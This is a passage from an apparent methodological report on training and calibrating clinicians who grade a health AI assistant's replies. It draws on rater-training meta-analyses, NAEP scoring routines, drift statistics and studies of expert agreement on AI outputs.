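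The table's results on how long the benefit lasts are encouraging, but they are weak evidence on their own. Each group had fewer than 20 students, who joined according to their timetables, and the courses lasted from two to thirteen hours. The two groups that improved had also started closer to the experts. The measure compares overall scores, so a student who was too harsh on one task and equally lenient on another would look perfectly accurate. When the same students rated how helpful and cooperative the worker was, no form of training made a detectable difference.

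### How much accuracy the training adds

Two meta-analyses combine the results of many such experiments. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) measured the effects of four kinds of training on halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy. It drew on 29 studies, only some of which tested frame-of-reference training. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that review with more than four times as many studies.

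Both found that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate, but the estimated effect shrank from *d* = 0.83 to *d* = 0.50. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues pass on some possible reasons from the later review, including the number of results each review combined and the way each measured accuracy. The later figure is the safer one to plan with because it rests on far more evidence. (Training in careful observation did nearly as well in the earlier review, at 0.77, but few researchers had tested it.)

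The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

*d* = (average accuracy with training − average accuracy without) / (standard deviation of accuracy between graders)

If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the average trained grader is more accurate than 69% of untrained graders at *d* = 0.50 and 80% at *d* = 0.83. Even so, at *d* = 0.50 a randomly chosen untrained grader would be more accurate than a randomly chosen trained one about 36% of the time, so differences between individual graders can matter more than the training.

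The number of errors the training prevents depends on how much graders differ before training. Suppose untrained clinicians catch 70% of unacceptable replies on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between clinicians. An effect of 0.50 standard deviations would raise the average to 75%. If the assistant drafts 10,000 replies a month, 30 of them unacceptable, and clinicians check them all, then 7.5 unacceptable replies a month would get through instead of 9. If the standard deviation were only 4 points, the average would rise to just 72%. This example assumes that the effect applies to catching unacceptable replies, whereas the experiments mostly measured how close ratings came to expert scores. The training is still cheap, since a 45-minute session takes as long as four or five reviews and costs $90 of a clinician's time.

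The size of the effect also depends on how accuracy is measured. Roch and colleagues found one of the largest gains in Borman's differential accuracy. For each dimension, researchers correlate a grader's scores with the reference scores across all the people rated, then average the correlations. Like a consistency ICC, the result is unaffected by how strict the grader is. So some of the best evidence for the training concerns whether graders put performances in the right order, not whether they are equally strict.

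A small 1998 study of essay marking found a similar result. According to Raczynski, Weigle had 16 graders score essays before and after training. Training made each grader more consistent, but the graders still differed in severity. Clinicians could likewise all rank replies correctly by safety but disagree about where "weak" becomes "unacceptable", and in pre-release review that threshold determines what patients see.

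### The gain is largest on poor work

Four experiments with 471 students at three American universities show where the training helps. The students watched two 15-minute videos, each showing a real executive meeting a subordinate in a role-play exercise. Experienced assessors had judged one executive above average and the other below average. Before watching, 302 of the students received 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training. The other 169 read through the same dimensions and watched a general video about assessing performance.

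The trained and untrained students gave the strong executive similar scores, but the untrained students gave the weak executive higher scores on five of the six ratings. The difference between the two executives accounted for 55% of the variation in the trained students' scores and 34% in the untrained students'. Training also reduced disagreement about how far apart the executives were, which accounted for 13% of the variation in the trained students' scores and 23% in the untrained students'.

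If this carries over to AI outputs, it is encouraging for high-stakes review, where missing a bad output is the more serious mistake. It also supports filling practice sets with weak and unacceptable replies, since graders seem to recognise good ones without much help. But the students saw only one strong performance and one weak one, so other differences between the two executives, such as age or manner, could have affected the scores. The 55% would also be lower in an ordinary batch, where most performances lie between the extremes.

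Another weakness of the comparison is that practice alone might explain the difference. The trained students had practised on a video and heard the correct scores, while the untrained students had not practised at all.

### Practice, feedback and explanation

McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, separated the effects of practice, feedback and training content. They argued that weak control groups in earlier experiments had made improvement too easy to show, and they designed a more demanding one. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the gain. Training content, meaning instruction in the standard itself, made graders agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate than the control group.

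A lecture on what "serious harm" means can leave ten clinicians with the same wrong interpretation. They discover the error only when they score a reply and see the reference score. A team that measured only agreement between graders would therefore conclude that the lecture had worked. For the same reason, any qualification test that clinicians must pass before grading should compare their scores with reference scores as well as with one another's.

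So most of a short session should go to scoring replies and going over the results. The explanation may still be worth keeping to help graders agree, which matters when any available clinician may grade a given reply.

Group discussion seems less important. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 graders on a statewide writing assessment to train either in a group or at their own pace while meeting one-to-one with a trainer. All then scored the same 50 essays. The two methods proved equally effective, although Raczynski had expected the groups to do better because graders could learn from one another's explanations. Self-paced training would be easier to arrange for clinicians who cannot all leave their wards at the same time. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much either method helped.

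An earlier comparison, by Knoch, Read and von Randow in 2007, found that self-paced online training did more to even out severity, while group training did more to reduce halo. But each method had only eight graders, the researchers had not assigned them at random, and the study had no expert scores to check accuracy against.

### Which examples to show

Anchor examples can change how graders apply a rubric. *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) describes an experiment in which different groups of graders scored the same writing samples with the same rubric but different sets of anchors. One set came from a single school grade and the other from three grades. Both the scores and the ranking of the samples differed depending on which set was used. Because each set was used by different graders, the anchors are only the presumed cause, though the analysis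 did allow for differences in how severely the graders scored.

The level of the scores would move if every anchor came from the current version of the health assistant, because "strong" would come to mean the best that this version can do. Clinicians may then call a reply strong when it would look weak beside one from a better system.

The change in how graders rank replies is more worrying. Suppose one reply is short and safe, and another is thorough but leaves out a minor caution. A clinician whose "strong" anchor is short and safe may prefer the first, while a colleague whose anchor is long and detailed may prefer the second. Graders learn from anchors which features matter, as well as how good a reply has to be. Correcting for severity could not restore a consistent ranking, because it moves all of a grader's scores in the same direction.

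Anyone comparing two assistants should use the same anchors for both, drawn from more than one assistant. The anchors at each level should also differ in length and style, so clinicians don't mistake either for quality. When a team replaces its anchors, it can have clinicians regrade some old replies using the new anchors. If the replies rank differently, scores from before and after the switch are not comparable.

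### Rubrics and scales for AI outputs

Two experiments from 2026 varied the materials that people used to grade AI outputs. The results show how much training can depend on those materials, although neither experiment compared trained graders with untrained ones.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the grader picks the better response in each of 1,147 pairs of AI responses. The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each pair, people wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions, working only from the user's request so that the responses could not influence the criteria.

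Two people experienced in evaluating language models then judged 100 of the pairs, using either the human-written rubrics or rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. They picked the better response 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% with the model-written ones, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini's accuracy as a grader also fell, from 83% to 54%.

In one example, the task was to write code that would convert every possible database query from one language to another, which no program could do. The human-written rubric required a response to admit this, while the model-written rubric called for particular software libraries. Under the model-written rubric, the honest response failed and one that falsely claimed to handle everything passed. On safety questions, model graders that wrote their own rubrics chose correctly only 25% to 39% of the time, which is worse than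 guessing. With human-written rubrics, they chose correctly at least 89% of the time. In another example, the model-written rubric gave credit for carrying out a request that the assistant should have refused.

With only two people, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but a drop of 31 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. Because nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the human-written rubrics from the harm of the model-written ones. Training graders to follow the model-written rubrics more closely could have made their judgements worse, so a team should have experts check a rubric before training anyone to use it, especially if a model wrote the first draft.

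The choice of numerical scale seems to matter less. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score 150 items, including chatbot answers and machine-written summaries, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Each student scored every item on all three scales, in random order, and could give fractional scores.

| Scale | Reliability of the 12-person average | Implied reliability of one person | Agreement between human and model averages |
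|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 |

The reliability of the panel's average hardly changes between scales. For one person, the difference in reliability between the best and worst scales is 0.08, as estimated with the Spearman-Brown formula.

That gap might not recur with other graders. It came almost entirely from the six men, whose reliability as a panel was 0.90 on the 0-to-5 scale and 0.84 on the 0-to-10 scale, while the six women's was 0.93 on both. With so few people, one or two erratic graders could produce the difference. People and models agreed most on the 0-to-5 scale overall, but 0 to 10 was better for chatbot answers and 0 to 100 was better for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. These results are not a strong reason to switch to a scale of bare numbers from a rubric that describes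 its levels, such as strong, weak and unacceptable.

### From students to practising experts

The evidence for training clinicians to grade AI outputs therefore comes mostly from experiments with students who rated recorded performances. In the four experiments with 471 students, 60% to 77% of the students at each university had never rated anyone's performance. These students had few habits to unlearn, which may have made them easy to train. Clinicians already have standards from their training and workplaces. They might gain less from training because they already know what good advice looks like, or more because their standards conflict.

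Some evidence suggests the results carry over to other groups. Roch and colleagues found no significant difference in the training's effect between types of participants. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues repeated their experiment with 42 employees, most of them managers or professionals such as nurses and lawyers. Those who took the combined course rated the worker's performance more accurately than those with no training, and previous experience of appraising people made no detectable difference. But the trained group's ratings were closer to the experts' from the start (0.7 points away, compared with 1.1 for the untrained group), so the training cannot account for the whole difference.

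There is less research on graders doing their real jobs. Dierdorff, Surface and Brown (2010) wrote in *Frame-of-Reference Training Effectiveness* that the evidence for the training was convincing, but that very little was known about who does better or worse in it. They ran a field study on how trainees' motivation affects what they learn. Clinicians who see grading as an interruption to their work may benefit less than students earning course credit.

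The reference scores are another weak point. In the four pooled experiments, three graduate students with an average of three years' experience as assessors rated each video separately and then agreed on a score. The experiments therefore measured how closely graders came to match those three students. Errors in the reference scores would be more harmful for AI outputs, because effective training would pass them on to other graders. If the senior clinicians who set the scores still believed the old advice about peanuts, everyone else would learn it through practice with feedback.

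A large organisation could test the training on its own graders by randomly choosing half of its clinicians to train now and half to train later, then having them all grade the same new replies, including some with faults planted by other experts. The main obstacle is the number of graders needed. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.50 with 80% power takes about 64 graders in each group, or about 33 if everyone also grades a batch beforehand and scores on the two batches correlate at 0.7. A team with a dozen clinicians could run the same trial but would probably miss an effect of that size.

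## How scoring programmes calibrate graders and keep them calibrated

Training can bring graders to the same standard on one day, but grading may last months, and new graders join along the way. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US school assessment that NCES runs, publishes its detailed routines for keeping graders consistent. In 2007, 187 graders scored 3.9 million written maths answers, including second scorings, according to NCES's *NAEP Scoring*. NAEP also compares students across years, so its graders must apply a standard that other people applied years earlier. A team that wants to know whether its AI assistant has improved since last year has the same problem.

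### From anchor papers to live scoring

NAEP first tries out each question on a national sample of students, which yields about 500 answers, according to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process*. A committee of educators and subject specialists reads some of them to check that the scoring guide (NAEP's name for a rubric) separates the score levels properly. The committee also oversees the choice of examples. NCES provides 200 sample answers per question for the anchor papers and the sets on which graders practise and qualify. The guide often changes at this stage but rarely after live scoring begins.

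Graders work in teams of 10 to 12, with a trainer and a supervisor. According to NCES, they learn one question and score every answer to it before moving on to the next. After the anchor papers, they get one or two practice sets of 10 to 12 papers, which each grader scores alone. The trainer counts how many people gave each score, may ask someone to explain theirs, and then reveals the correct one. NCES says the first set is usually fairly straightforward and the second is harder.

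For long answers and some difficult short ones, graders must then pass a test. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* describes two sets of 10 to 12 papers that already have agreed scores. The papers cover every score level, common kinds of answer and, in some subjects, different qualities of answer within a level, such as a high 2 and a low 2. The low 2 is a good test of whether a grader knows where level 2 ends and level 1 begins. The pass mark falls as the number of levels rises:

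| Points on the scale | Exact agreement required | Correct scores needed on 12 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 11 |
| 3 | 80% | 10 |
| 4 to 6 | 70% | 9 |

If a grader fails, the trainer can let them score on probation under closer monitoring, give them more training, or ask for their removal from that question or the whole project. Massachusetts is stricter. Its Department of Elementary and Secondary Education says graders of state tests get two attempts at a qualifying set, and those who fail may not score that question. The department also has graders answer each question themselves before they discuss the rubric. Clinicians could do the same with little extra work. A clinician who has already written her own advice about the cold-and-flu sachet may be quicker to notice that a reply leaves out the daily limit.

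### How programmes catch drift

To prevent drift, a NAEP trainer can give the whole team the same 10 to 20 papers after lunch or any other long break, and go over the standard again if the scores have moved (NCES, *Calibration*). Supervisors also reread scored papers, which NAEP calls backreading. The target is at least 5% of all scoring each day, starting with the graders who struggled in training (NCES, *Backreading*). When several graders need the same correction, the supervisor is advised to stop the team and retrain everyone together.

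A second grader also independently scores 25% of answers in small national samples and 5% in large state samples. NCES expects kappa to be above 0.7 on questions with two or three points and above 0.6 on longer scales. If agreement on a question is too low, NAEP rescores the whole set of answers. A health assistant's team should not copy these limits for live traffic, where the two competent clinicians in the earlier example had a kappa of only 0.08.

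Second scoring cannot reveal drift that the whole team shares, such as a growing tolerance of replies that omit the daily paracetamol limit. To detect it, a team needs to rescore outputs that were first scored before the drift began. NAEP has its current graders rescore answers from earlier assessments. In 2020, for example, graders rescored nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 (NCES, *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*). Agreement with the old scores should be within 8 percentage points of the earlier graders' agreement with one another, or within 10 percentage points for answers scored on a four- to six-point scale.

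Other programmes hide papers that experts have already scored among the ordinary ones. *The Quest for Consistency*, by the American scoring company Measurement Incorporated, recommends such papers because they provide a reference from outside the panel.

Agreement can stay high while the standard moves, so NCES has also tested whether the average score changed:

*t* = (average new score − average old score) / (standard error of the difference)

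Suppose clinicians regrade 100 old replies, with 0 for unacceptable, 1 for weak and 2 for strong, and change ten of them by one level. Exact agreement is 90% whichever way the ten moved. If five went up and five went down, *t* is 0, which shows no sign of drift. If all ten went up, *t* is 3.3, and the clinicians have probably become more lenient. NCES's *t statistics* describes a procedure in which scoring stopped whenever *t* rose above 1.5 or fell below -1.5. When each check covers many papers, about 15% of checks would raise a false alarm, but a false alarm leads to little more than a discussion.

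The choice of old papers to rescore also matters. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that both exact agreement and *t* can be misleading unless analysts reweight the rescored papers. In an extreme case, the health assistant's team picks 50 replies that clinicians once rejected and 50 that they accepted. Most rejections in live traffic are false alarms, so equally strict clinicians (who catch 80% of unacceptable replies and wrongly reject 2% of the rest) would reject only about five of the first 50 again, plus one of the others. Rejections would fall from 50 to six although nobody's standard had changed. Weighting each group by its share of live traffic would remove this apparent change in strictness.

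### What predicts an accurate grader

The best data on how well these routines work come from *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022). Palermo, who works for Measurement Incorporated, studied the scoring of a 2017 English test that about 1.7 million American students took. Experts had already scored 5% of the answers the graders were given, and the scoring system hid these among the rest. The 1,329 graders gave the hidden answers 644,670 scores on a scale from 0 to 2. The average grader differed from the experts by one point on about one answer in seven.

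Differences between graders accounted for only 3% of the variation in these errors, and differences between answers for 22%. Most of the remainder had no identified source, though some of it may come from particular graders misjudging particular answers. Palermo thinks that training, qualifying tests and monitoring probably kept the differences between graders small. That is plausible, but there was no untrained comparison group, and the data exclude anyone who failed to qualify.

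Graders who did better in the qualifying test were only slightly more accurate later. The clearest warning sign in the test was a score two levels away from the correct one. Graders who had given such a score later made about one more one-point error per 50 answers than graders with similar rates of exact agreement in the test. Scoring experience, higher degrees and a current teaching job made no detectable difference. The panel's overall accuracy did not change over time, although individual graders' accuracy did.

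This is a reason for a team choosing among clinicians to trust their results on pre-scored replies more than their seniority. It is weak evidence for replacing clinicians with non-clinicians, because all the graders had degrees and marking a short school answer takes less specialised knowledge than spotting a wrong dose.

Palermo also notes that earlier research found qualifying tests unreliable, largely because they are short. In this programme, graders needed 70% on at least one of two ten-paper sets. Someone who grades 60% of papers correctly has a 38% chance of passing one set and a 62% chance of passing at least one of the two. These figures ignore a rule that failed anyone who was two levels off. Many weak graders therefore pass the test, and the programme has to use hidden papers to find them afterwards.

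How specific the rubric is may also matter. Graders made about four more one-point errors per 100 answers on writing tasks, which had general rubrics, than on research tasks, which had a rubric for each question. Palermo considers the specific rubrics a likely reason, but the research answers were also more clearly right or wrong.

### The same methods in studies of AI outputs

*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare the clinical reasoning of AI models with that of doctors and medical students. Three examiners will score responses on 13 aspects of reasoning, each from 1 to 3. They have already had frame-of-reference training. Under the protocol, they had to reach an ICC above 0.85 on practice cases before scoring study responses.

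Two examiners will score each response independently. If they differ by more than one point on any aspect, a third examiner will score the response without seeing their scores, and the final score will be the median of the three. On a three-point scale, this happens only when one examiner gives a 1 and the other a 3. The median is then always the third examiner's score, so that examiner alone determines the final score.

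This rule would miss the most important disagreements about the health assistant. "Weak" and "unacceptable" are only one level apart, but the difference determines whether a patient sees the reply. If only one of the two clinicians rates a reply "unacceptable", the team should send it to a third.

Agha and colleagues will recalculate the ICC after every 20 to 50 ratings and recalibrate the examiners if it falls below 0.75. Such small batches give noisy estimates. If the true ICC were 0.85 and each check used 20 responses with two scores each, roughly one check in nine would fall below 0.75 by chance. The team expects results in winter 2027, so there is no evidence yet on how well these rules work.

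A completed study used different rules. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, put 53 questions about lung cancer prognosis to five chatbots. Five healthcare professionals first calibrated their grading and then scored all 265 responses without knowing which chatbot had written them. During calibration they reviewed a disagreement if it met any of these conditions:

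- They differed on whether a response was safe.
- Their scores for accuracy or empathy, on scales from 1 to 5, were at least two points apart.
- They interpreted an item on one of the standard information-quality checklists differently.

These rules suit high-stakes work because they call for discussion of every difference over safety but not of small differences over tone. In the formal scoring, each professional graded independently, and a majority vote decided the safety grade. Kappa for safety was 0.89.

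The paper reports no agreement figure from before calibration, so it is hard to know how much calibration contributed to that agreement. The definition of "unsafe" may also have helped, because it covered any response that failed to state that AI-generated information should not replace a clinician's advice, and graders can easily agree on whether such a statement is there.

### Measure agreement before adjudication

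Agha and colleagues will calculate reliability from the two examiners' original scores, before any adjudication. In the practice batch of 100 replies, the two clinicians disagreed on six, and their agreement on rejections was 40%. If a senior clinician settles those six and agreement is calculated from the final grades, it is 100%. But the next reply may have only one reviewer, and if that reviewer rejects it, the original 40% is the better guide to whether a colleague would have rejected it too. A team should therefore store each clinician's first grade permanently, even when a later one replaces it.

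Measurement Incorporated warns that third readings make scores less comparable. If a team comparing two assistants adjudicated only disputed replies, the assistant with more disputes would have more of its grades set by the senior clinician, who might be stricter than the other graders. The company's alternative is to cancel scores that clearly indicate an error and have those answers scored again, and to rescore the work of graders who do badly on hidden papers. In pre-release review, a third opinion is still worth having because stopping a dangerous reply matters more than comparability.

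### A calibration procedure for the health assistant

The plan below adapts these routines to the assistant's three levels. Its last column shows which parts research supports and which rest only on established practice or judgement.

| Step | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Build a pool | Three senior clinicians independently grade 150 replies | Independent grading is established practice; the numbers are judgement |
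| Choose anchors | 3 strong, 4 weak, 5 unacceptable | Judgement |
| Practise | Two sets of 10, easier set first, with feedback after each | Experiments support practice with feedback; the set size is NAEP practice |
| Qualify | 40 replies, 20 of them unacceptable; at most 2 missed and at most 2 wrongly rejected | Calculation, with limits set by judgement |
| Check for drift | Hidden pre-scored replies make up 5% of the work, and half are unacceptable | The 5% is established practice; the half is judgement |
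| Recalibrate | 10 shared replies after a week away or a change of rubric | NAEP recalibrates after breaks; the interval is judgement |
| Adjudicate | A third clinician decides any split over "unacceptable" | Judgement |

Grading the pool takes 75 hours and costs $9,000. A random sample of 150 replies would contain too few unacceptable ones, so the team has to look for them in complaints and older versions of the assistant, or plant faults in good replies. Great Schools Partnership's *Exemplar Identification Protocol* (2016), a draft guide for American teachers, suggests that everyone first score the work without knowing the others' scores. The group then sorts the work into pieces that got the same score from everyone and pieces that did not, and discusses both piles. The agreed pile is worth discussing because two clinicians may call a reply weak for incompatible reasons.

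No experiment described so far tested how many anchors work best. Twelve anchors are few enough for a clinician to remember and allow more than one example at each level. The unacceptable level gets the most anchors because the most serious mistakes happen there, and because untrained students in the earlier experiments were too generous mainly to poor work.

Most of the anchors should lie close to a boundary. Clinicians need little help with the reply that recommends both medicines every four hours. They are more likely to disagree about a pair like this:

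- "You can have the sachet, but leave four hours between it and the tablets."
- "You can have the sachet, but leave four hours between it and the tablets, and take no more than four doses of the two combined in 24 hours."

If each dose contains 1,000 mg of paracetamol, a patient who follows the first reply around the clock could take 6,000 mg in a day. The second reply keeps the total to 4,000 mg. It is still weak because it never mentions the shared ingredient, but the first is unacceptable. Comparing the two shows clinicians exactly which omission makes a reply unacceptable rather than weak. NAEP's high and low 2s serve a similar purpose, though the view that such pairs teach more than clear examples is a judgement. The senior clinicians must agree on the level of each reply.

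Each anchor needs a short note giving the deciding fault, the harm it could cause and the smallest change that would alter the grade. For the first reply above, the note might read: "This reply is unacceptable because it gives no daily limit, so a patient could take 6,000 mg. Adding a limit of four doses would raise the grade to weak." NAEP likewise annotates its training papers, and its trainers and supervisors keep notes on every scoring decision. Clinicians should also write a reason for each rejection and for each grade that turns out to differ from a reference score.

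NAEP's 80% rule for three-point scales would be too loose for qualifying clinicians here. If a set of 12 replies included four unacceptable ones, a clinician could miss two of them and still pass. A clinician who catches 95% of unacceptable replies has a 92% chance of missing no more than two of the 20 in the longer test, while one who catches 80% has a 21% chance. The longer test takes nearly seven hours and costs $800 per clinician, which is hard to justify for low-risk outputs.

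**Hidden checks.** If 0.3% of replies are unacceptable, a clinician who reviews 400 a month will see about one unacceptable reply, far too few to show whether she is still catching them. If 5% of her work were hidden checks, she would also see about ten unacceptable replies that had already been scored. The software must keep every planted reply from reaching a patient, even if she approves it.

**Changing the rubric.** When a clinician's grade differs from the reference score, her written reason shows what needs fixing. If she overlooked the missing limit, she needs practice in spotting omissions. If she saw it but ignored a rule in the rubric, she needs retraining. But if several clinicians saw it and the rubric has no rule for how serious it is, the senior clinicians should add one, because retraining would only teach somebody's unwritten opinion. It is sensible, though again a judgement,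 to add a rule when a third of the clinicians give the same wrong grade for the same reason, or when the senior clinicians are split. NCES's *Scoring Monitoring* describes a similar diagnosis, in which specialists help trainers work out whether a team's problem lies in the training or with particular graders.

The clinician may also be right and the reference score wrong. If she rejects a reply because it gives outdated advice about peanuts, she should not have to retrain until she accepts it.

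**Versions.** NAEP keeps its scoring guides almost fixed so that results stay comparable, and adds notes when new kinds of answer appear. According to NCES's *Archiving Scoring Materials*, staff archive the revised guides after each session, along with the anchor, practice, qualifying and calibration sets. Medical advice changes, so the health assistant's team can't leave its anchors unchanged for years. It should give the rubric and anchors a single version number, store that number with every grade, and record which guideline each anchor relies on. When a guideline changes, the team can find the affected anchors and the old grades that depended on them.

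A note that only clarifies a rule can stay within the current version, but any change that would move an anchor to another level should start a new version. Clinicians then regrade 50 old replies under the new version, at a cost of $1,000. If the number they call strong falls from 35 to 32, a drop of six percentage points, a similar drop in the next month's figures is no reason to think the assistant got worse.

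### Does calibration manufacture consensus?

Critics can object that calibration produces agreement by training graders out of legitimate disagreement. Graders practise until they match the reference scores, those who don't are removed, and the programme then reports that its graders agree. NCES describes live scoring as an attempt to "develop consensus/agreement". McCusker and Hauenstein's training experiment shows the danger, since instruction in the standard raised agreement but not accuracy.

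The study designs give the objection some support. Agha and colleagues began with seven clinical cases and dropped two because the experts who wrote them could not agree on an ideal answer. The remaining cases are easier to score fairly, but the study will measure reliability only where experts already agree, and real patients also present cases on which experts disagree.

The strength of the objection depends on what the clinicians disagree about. Some disagreements are about what words in the rubric mean, such as "serious harm". Calibration should remove these, because otherwise a patient's safety would depend on who was on duty. Other disagreements are about medicine or how much risk is acceptable. One clinician may want every patient with mild chest pain sent to hospital, while another worries about the harm of needless visits. Practice on anchors can't show which of them is right. A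 service may still need a single rule for releasing replies, but someone with clinical authority should choose it openly and write it into the rubric, rather than let the trainer's choice of anchors determine it.

Agreement between calibrated clinicians is therefore good evidence that they apply the rubric consistently, but very weak evidence that the rubric is right. A team can keep some of the lost information by letting clinicians grade by the rubric and separately mark that they think it is wrong. It can also keep replies on which the senior clinicians remain divided, label them as disputed and report how common they are. Removing them from a sample review would make the assistant's results look more certain than they are.

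A more demanding check would use outside clinicians who have never seen the anchors. Once or twice a year, they could grade a few dozen replies by their own professional standards. They would agree with one another less than the trained panel does, but if most of them rejected replies that the panel routinely accepts, the senior clinicians would have good reason to re-examine the anchors.

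## How far experts agree when they grade AI outputs

Published measures of expert agreement on AI outputs range from below 0.1 to above 0.95, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the graders were practising clinicians, so a lack of expertise can't explain the low figures. The studies differ in what graders had to decide, which outputs they saw, and how agreement was calculated.

### Two panels on suicide risk

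VERA-MH is the closest match to the health assistant because its main rating levels (best practice, suboptimal and high potential for harm) are nearly the same as the assistant's. Bentley and colleagues simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and AI-played users whose risk of suicide ranged from none to immediate. Six clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience were trained and calibrated as graders. Three of them, one psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists, independently rated each conversation without knowing which of three chatbots had taken part. They rated five dimensions of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help.

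The three clinicians rated 90 conversations on five dimensions, for a total of 450 items. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). All three clinicians agreed on 336 items (75%), and on all but one of the rest, two agreed and the third differed. The published counts also imply that when one clinician saw a high potential for harm, a given colleague agreed between 72% and 90% of the time. The equivalent figure for the two clinicians in the invented practice batch was 40%.

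Agreement was easier on this task because many of the faults were easy to identify and harm was common. Of the 322 ratings of high potential for harm, 144 were for the chatbot's failure to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe, and a clinician can search a transcript for that question. Harm made up 24% of all ratings, so rarity did not lower alpha the way it lowers kappa in live traffic.

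Yet the most common disagreement was also the most serious. In 63 of the 229 pairs of ratings that differed, one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The worst fault sets the rating, so a different answer to one item on the form can move it from the top level to the bottom. The health assistant's rubric has the same weakness. A clinician who overlooks a missing daily limit may rate a reply strong, while a colleague who notices the omission rates it unacceptable.

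The researchers checked for drift after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback each time. Alpha fell only slightly, from 0.81 for the first 30 conversations to 0.78 for the first 60 and 0.77 for all 90, though it might have fallen further without the feedback. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that led the study. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared employer, with its own procedures and risk guidelines, may have inflated agreement.

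*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result on similar material. Three certified psychiatrists used a calibrated rubric to grade 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. They scored eight factors, and the ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. On one factor, alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. Some psychiatrists were also consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where it matters most, and best on replies about ADHD.

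The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians shared an employer, got feedback as they went and read whole conversations, while the psychiatrists read single replies. The form probably mattered a lot too, because the VERA-MH form breaks each judgement into specific items, 30 in all, whereas a five-point scale leaves more room for each psychiatrist's own view of good care. A calibrated rubric and certified experts do not guarantee agreement about safety.

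### Physicians on HealthBench

HealthBench (Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) offers far more data. A physician reads a conversation, an AI response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The decisions covered 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a decision.

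The physicians marked criteria as "met" 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most often on criteria about seeking missing context (30% of cases) and about emergency referrals (26%). The disagreement about emergency referrals is worrying for a health service, because a patient with chest pain needs the same advice whichever clinician is on duty.

If physicians split on 22.5% of cases, they agreed on about 77.5%, which is higher than the 55% to 75% agreement Arora and colleagues report. The two figures almost certainly use different statistics. HealthBench measures agreement with macro-F1, which, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, gives "met" and "not met" equal weight however rare either is. For two graders, macro-F1 is the average of their agreement on acceptances and their agreement on rejections.

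The published rates are enough to reconstruct a typical pair of physicians, assuming that both choose "met" equally often:

| Per 100 cases | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 65.75 | 11.25 | 77 |
| First physician: not met | 11.25 | 11.75 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Agreement on "met" is 65.75 / 77, or 85%, and agreement on "not met" is 11.75 / 23, or 51%. Their average is 68%, which is within the range of 55% to 75%. *MeditronFO* (2026) calculated the physicians' macro-F1 directly from the same judgements and got 67%. The range seems to reflect differences between themes, since Borgohain and Mariathas report macro-F1 values from 0.57 to 0.73 across them.

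The same table gives an approximate kappa. Chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646, so kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.36. The 51% is more informative for anyone planning to use a single reviewer, because it means that when one physician says a response fails a criterion, a second physician agrees about half the time.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of grades. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, slightly less often than the HealthBench physicians, but their kappa was higher (0.51 versus 0.36). The figures imply that chance agreement was close to 50%, so "met" and "not met" must have been about equally common. The higher kappa therefore does not necessarily mean that these physicians were better graders.

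The Japanese data also show that adjudication can make a panel look more consistent than it is. Macro-F1 was 0.76 between the two physicians, but 0.86 and 0.90 between each of them and the final adjudicated grades.

### Choosing the better piece of work

Outside medicine, experts often compare two outputs instead of grading each one. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts in each occupation read the request and its reference files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, including one by a human professional. The blinding was imperfect because some outputs contained clues to which model had produced them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

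To measure agreement, the researchers gave each expert's choice a score *H*: 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts who judged the same piece of work:

Agreement = average of 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two experts score 1 if they make the same choice, 0 if they make opposite choices, and 0.5 if one prefers an output and the other calls a tie. Agreement averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between an expert and a model grader.

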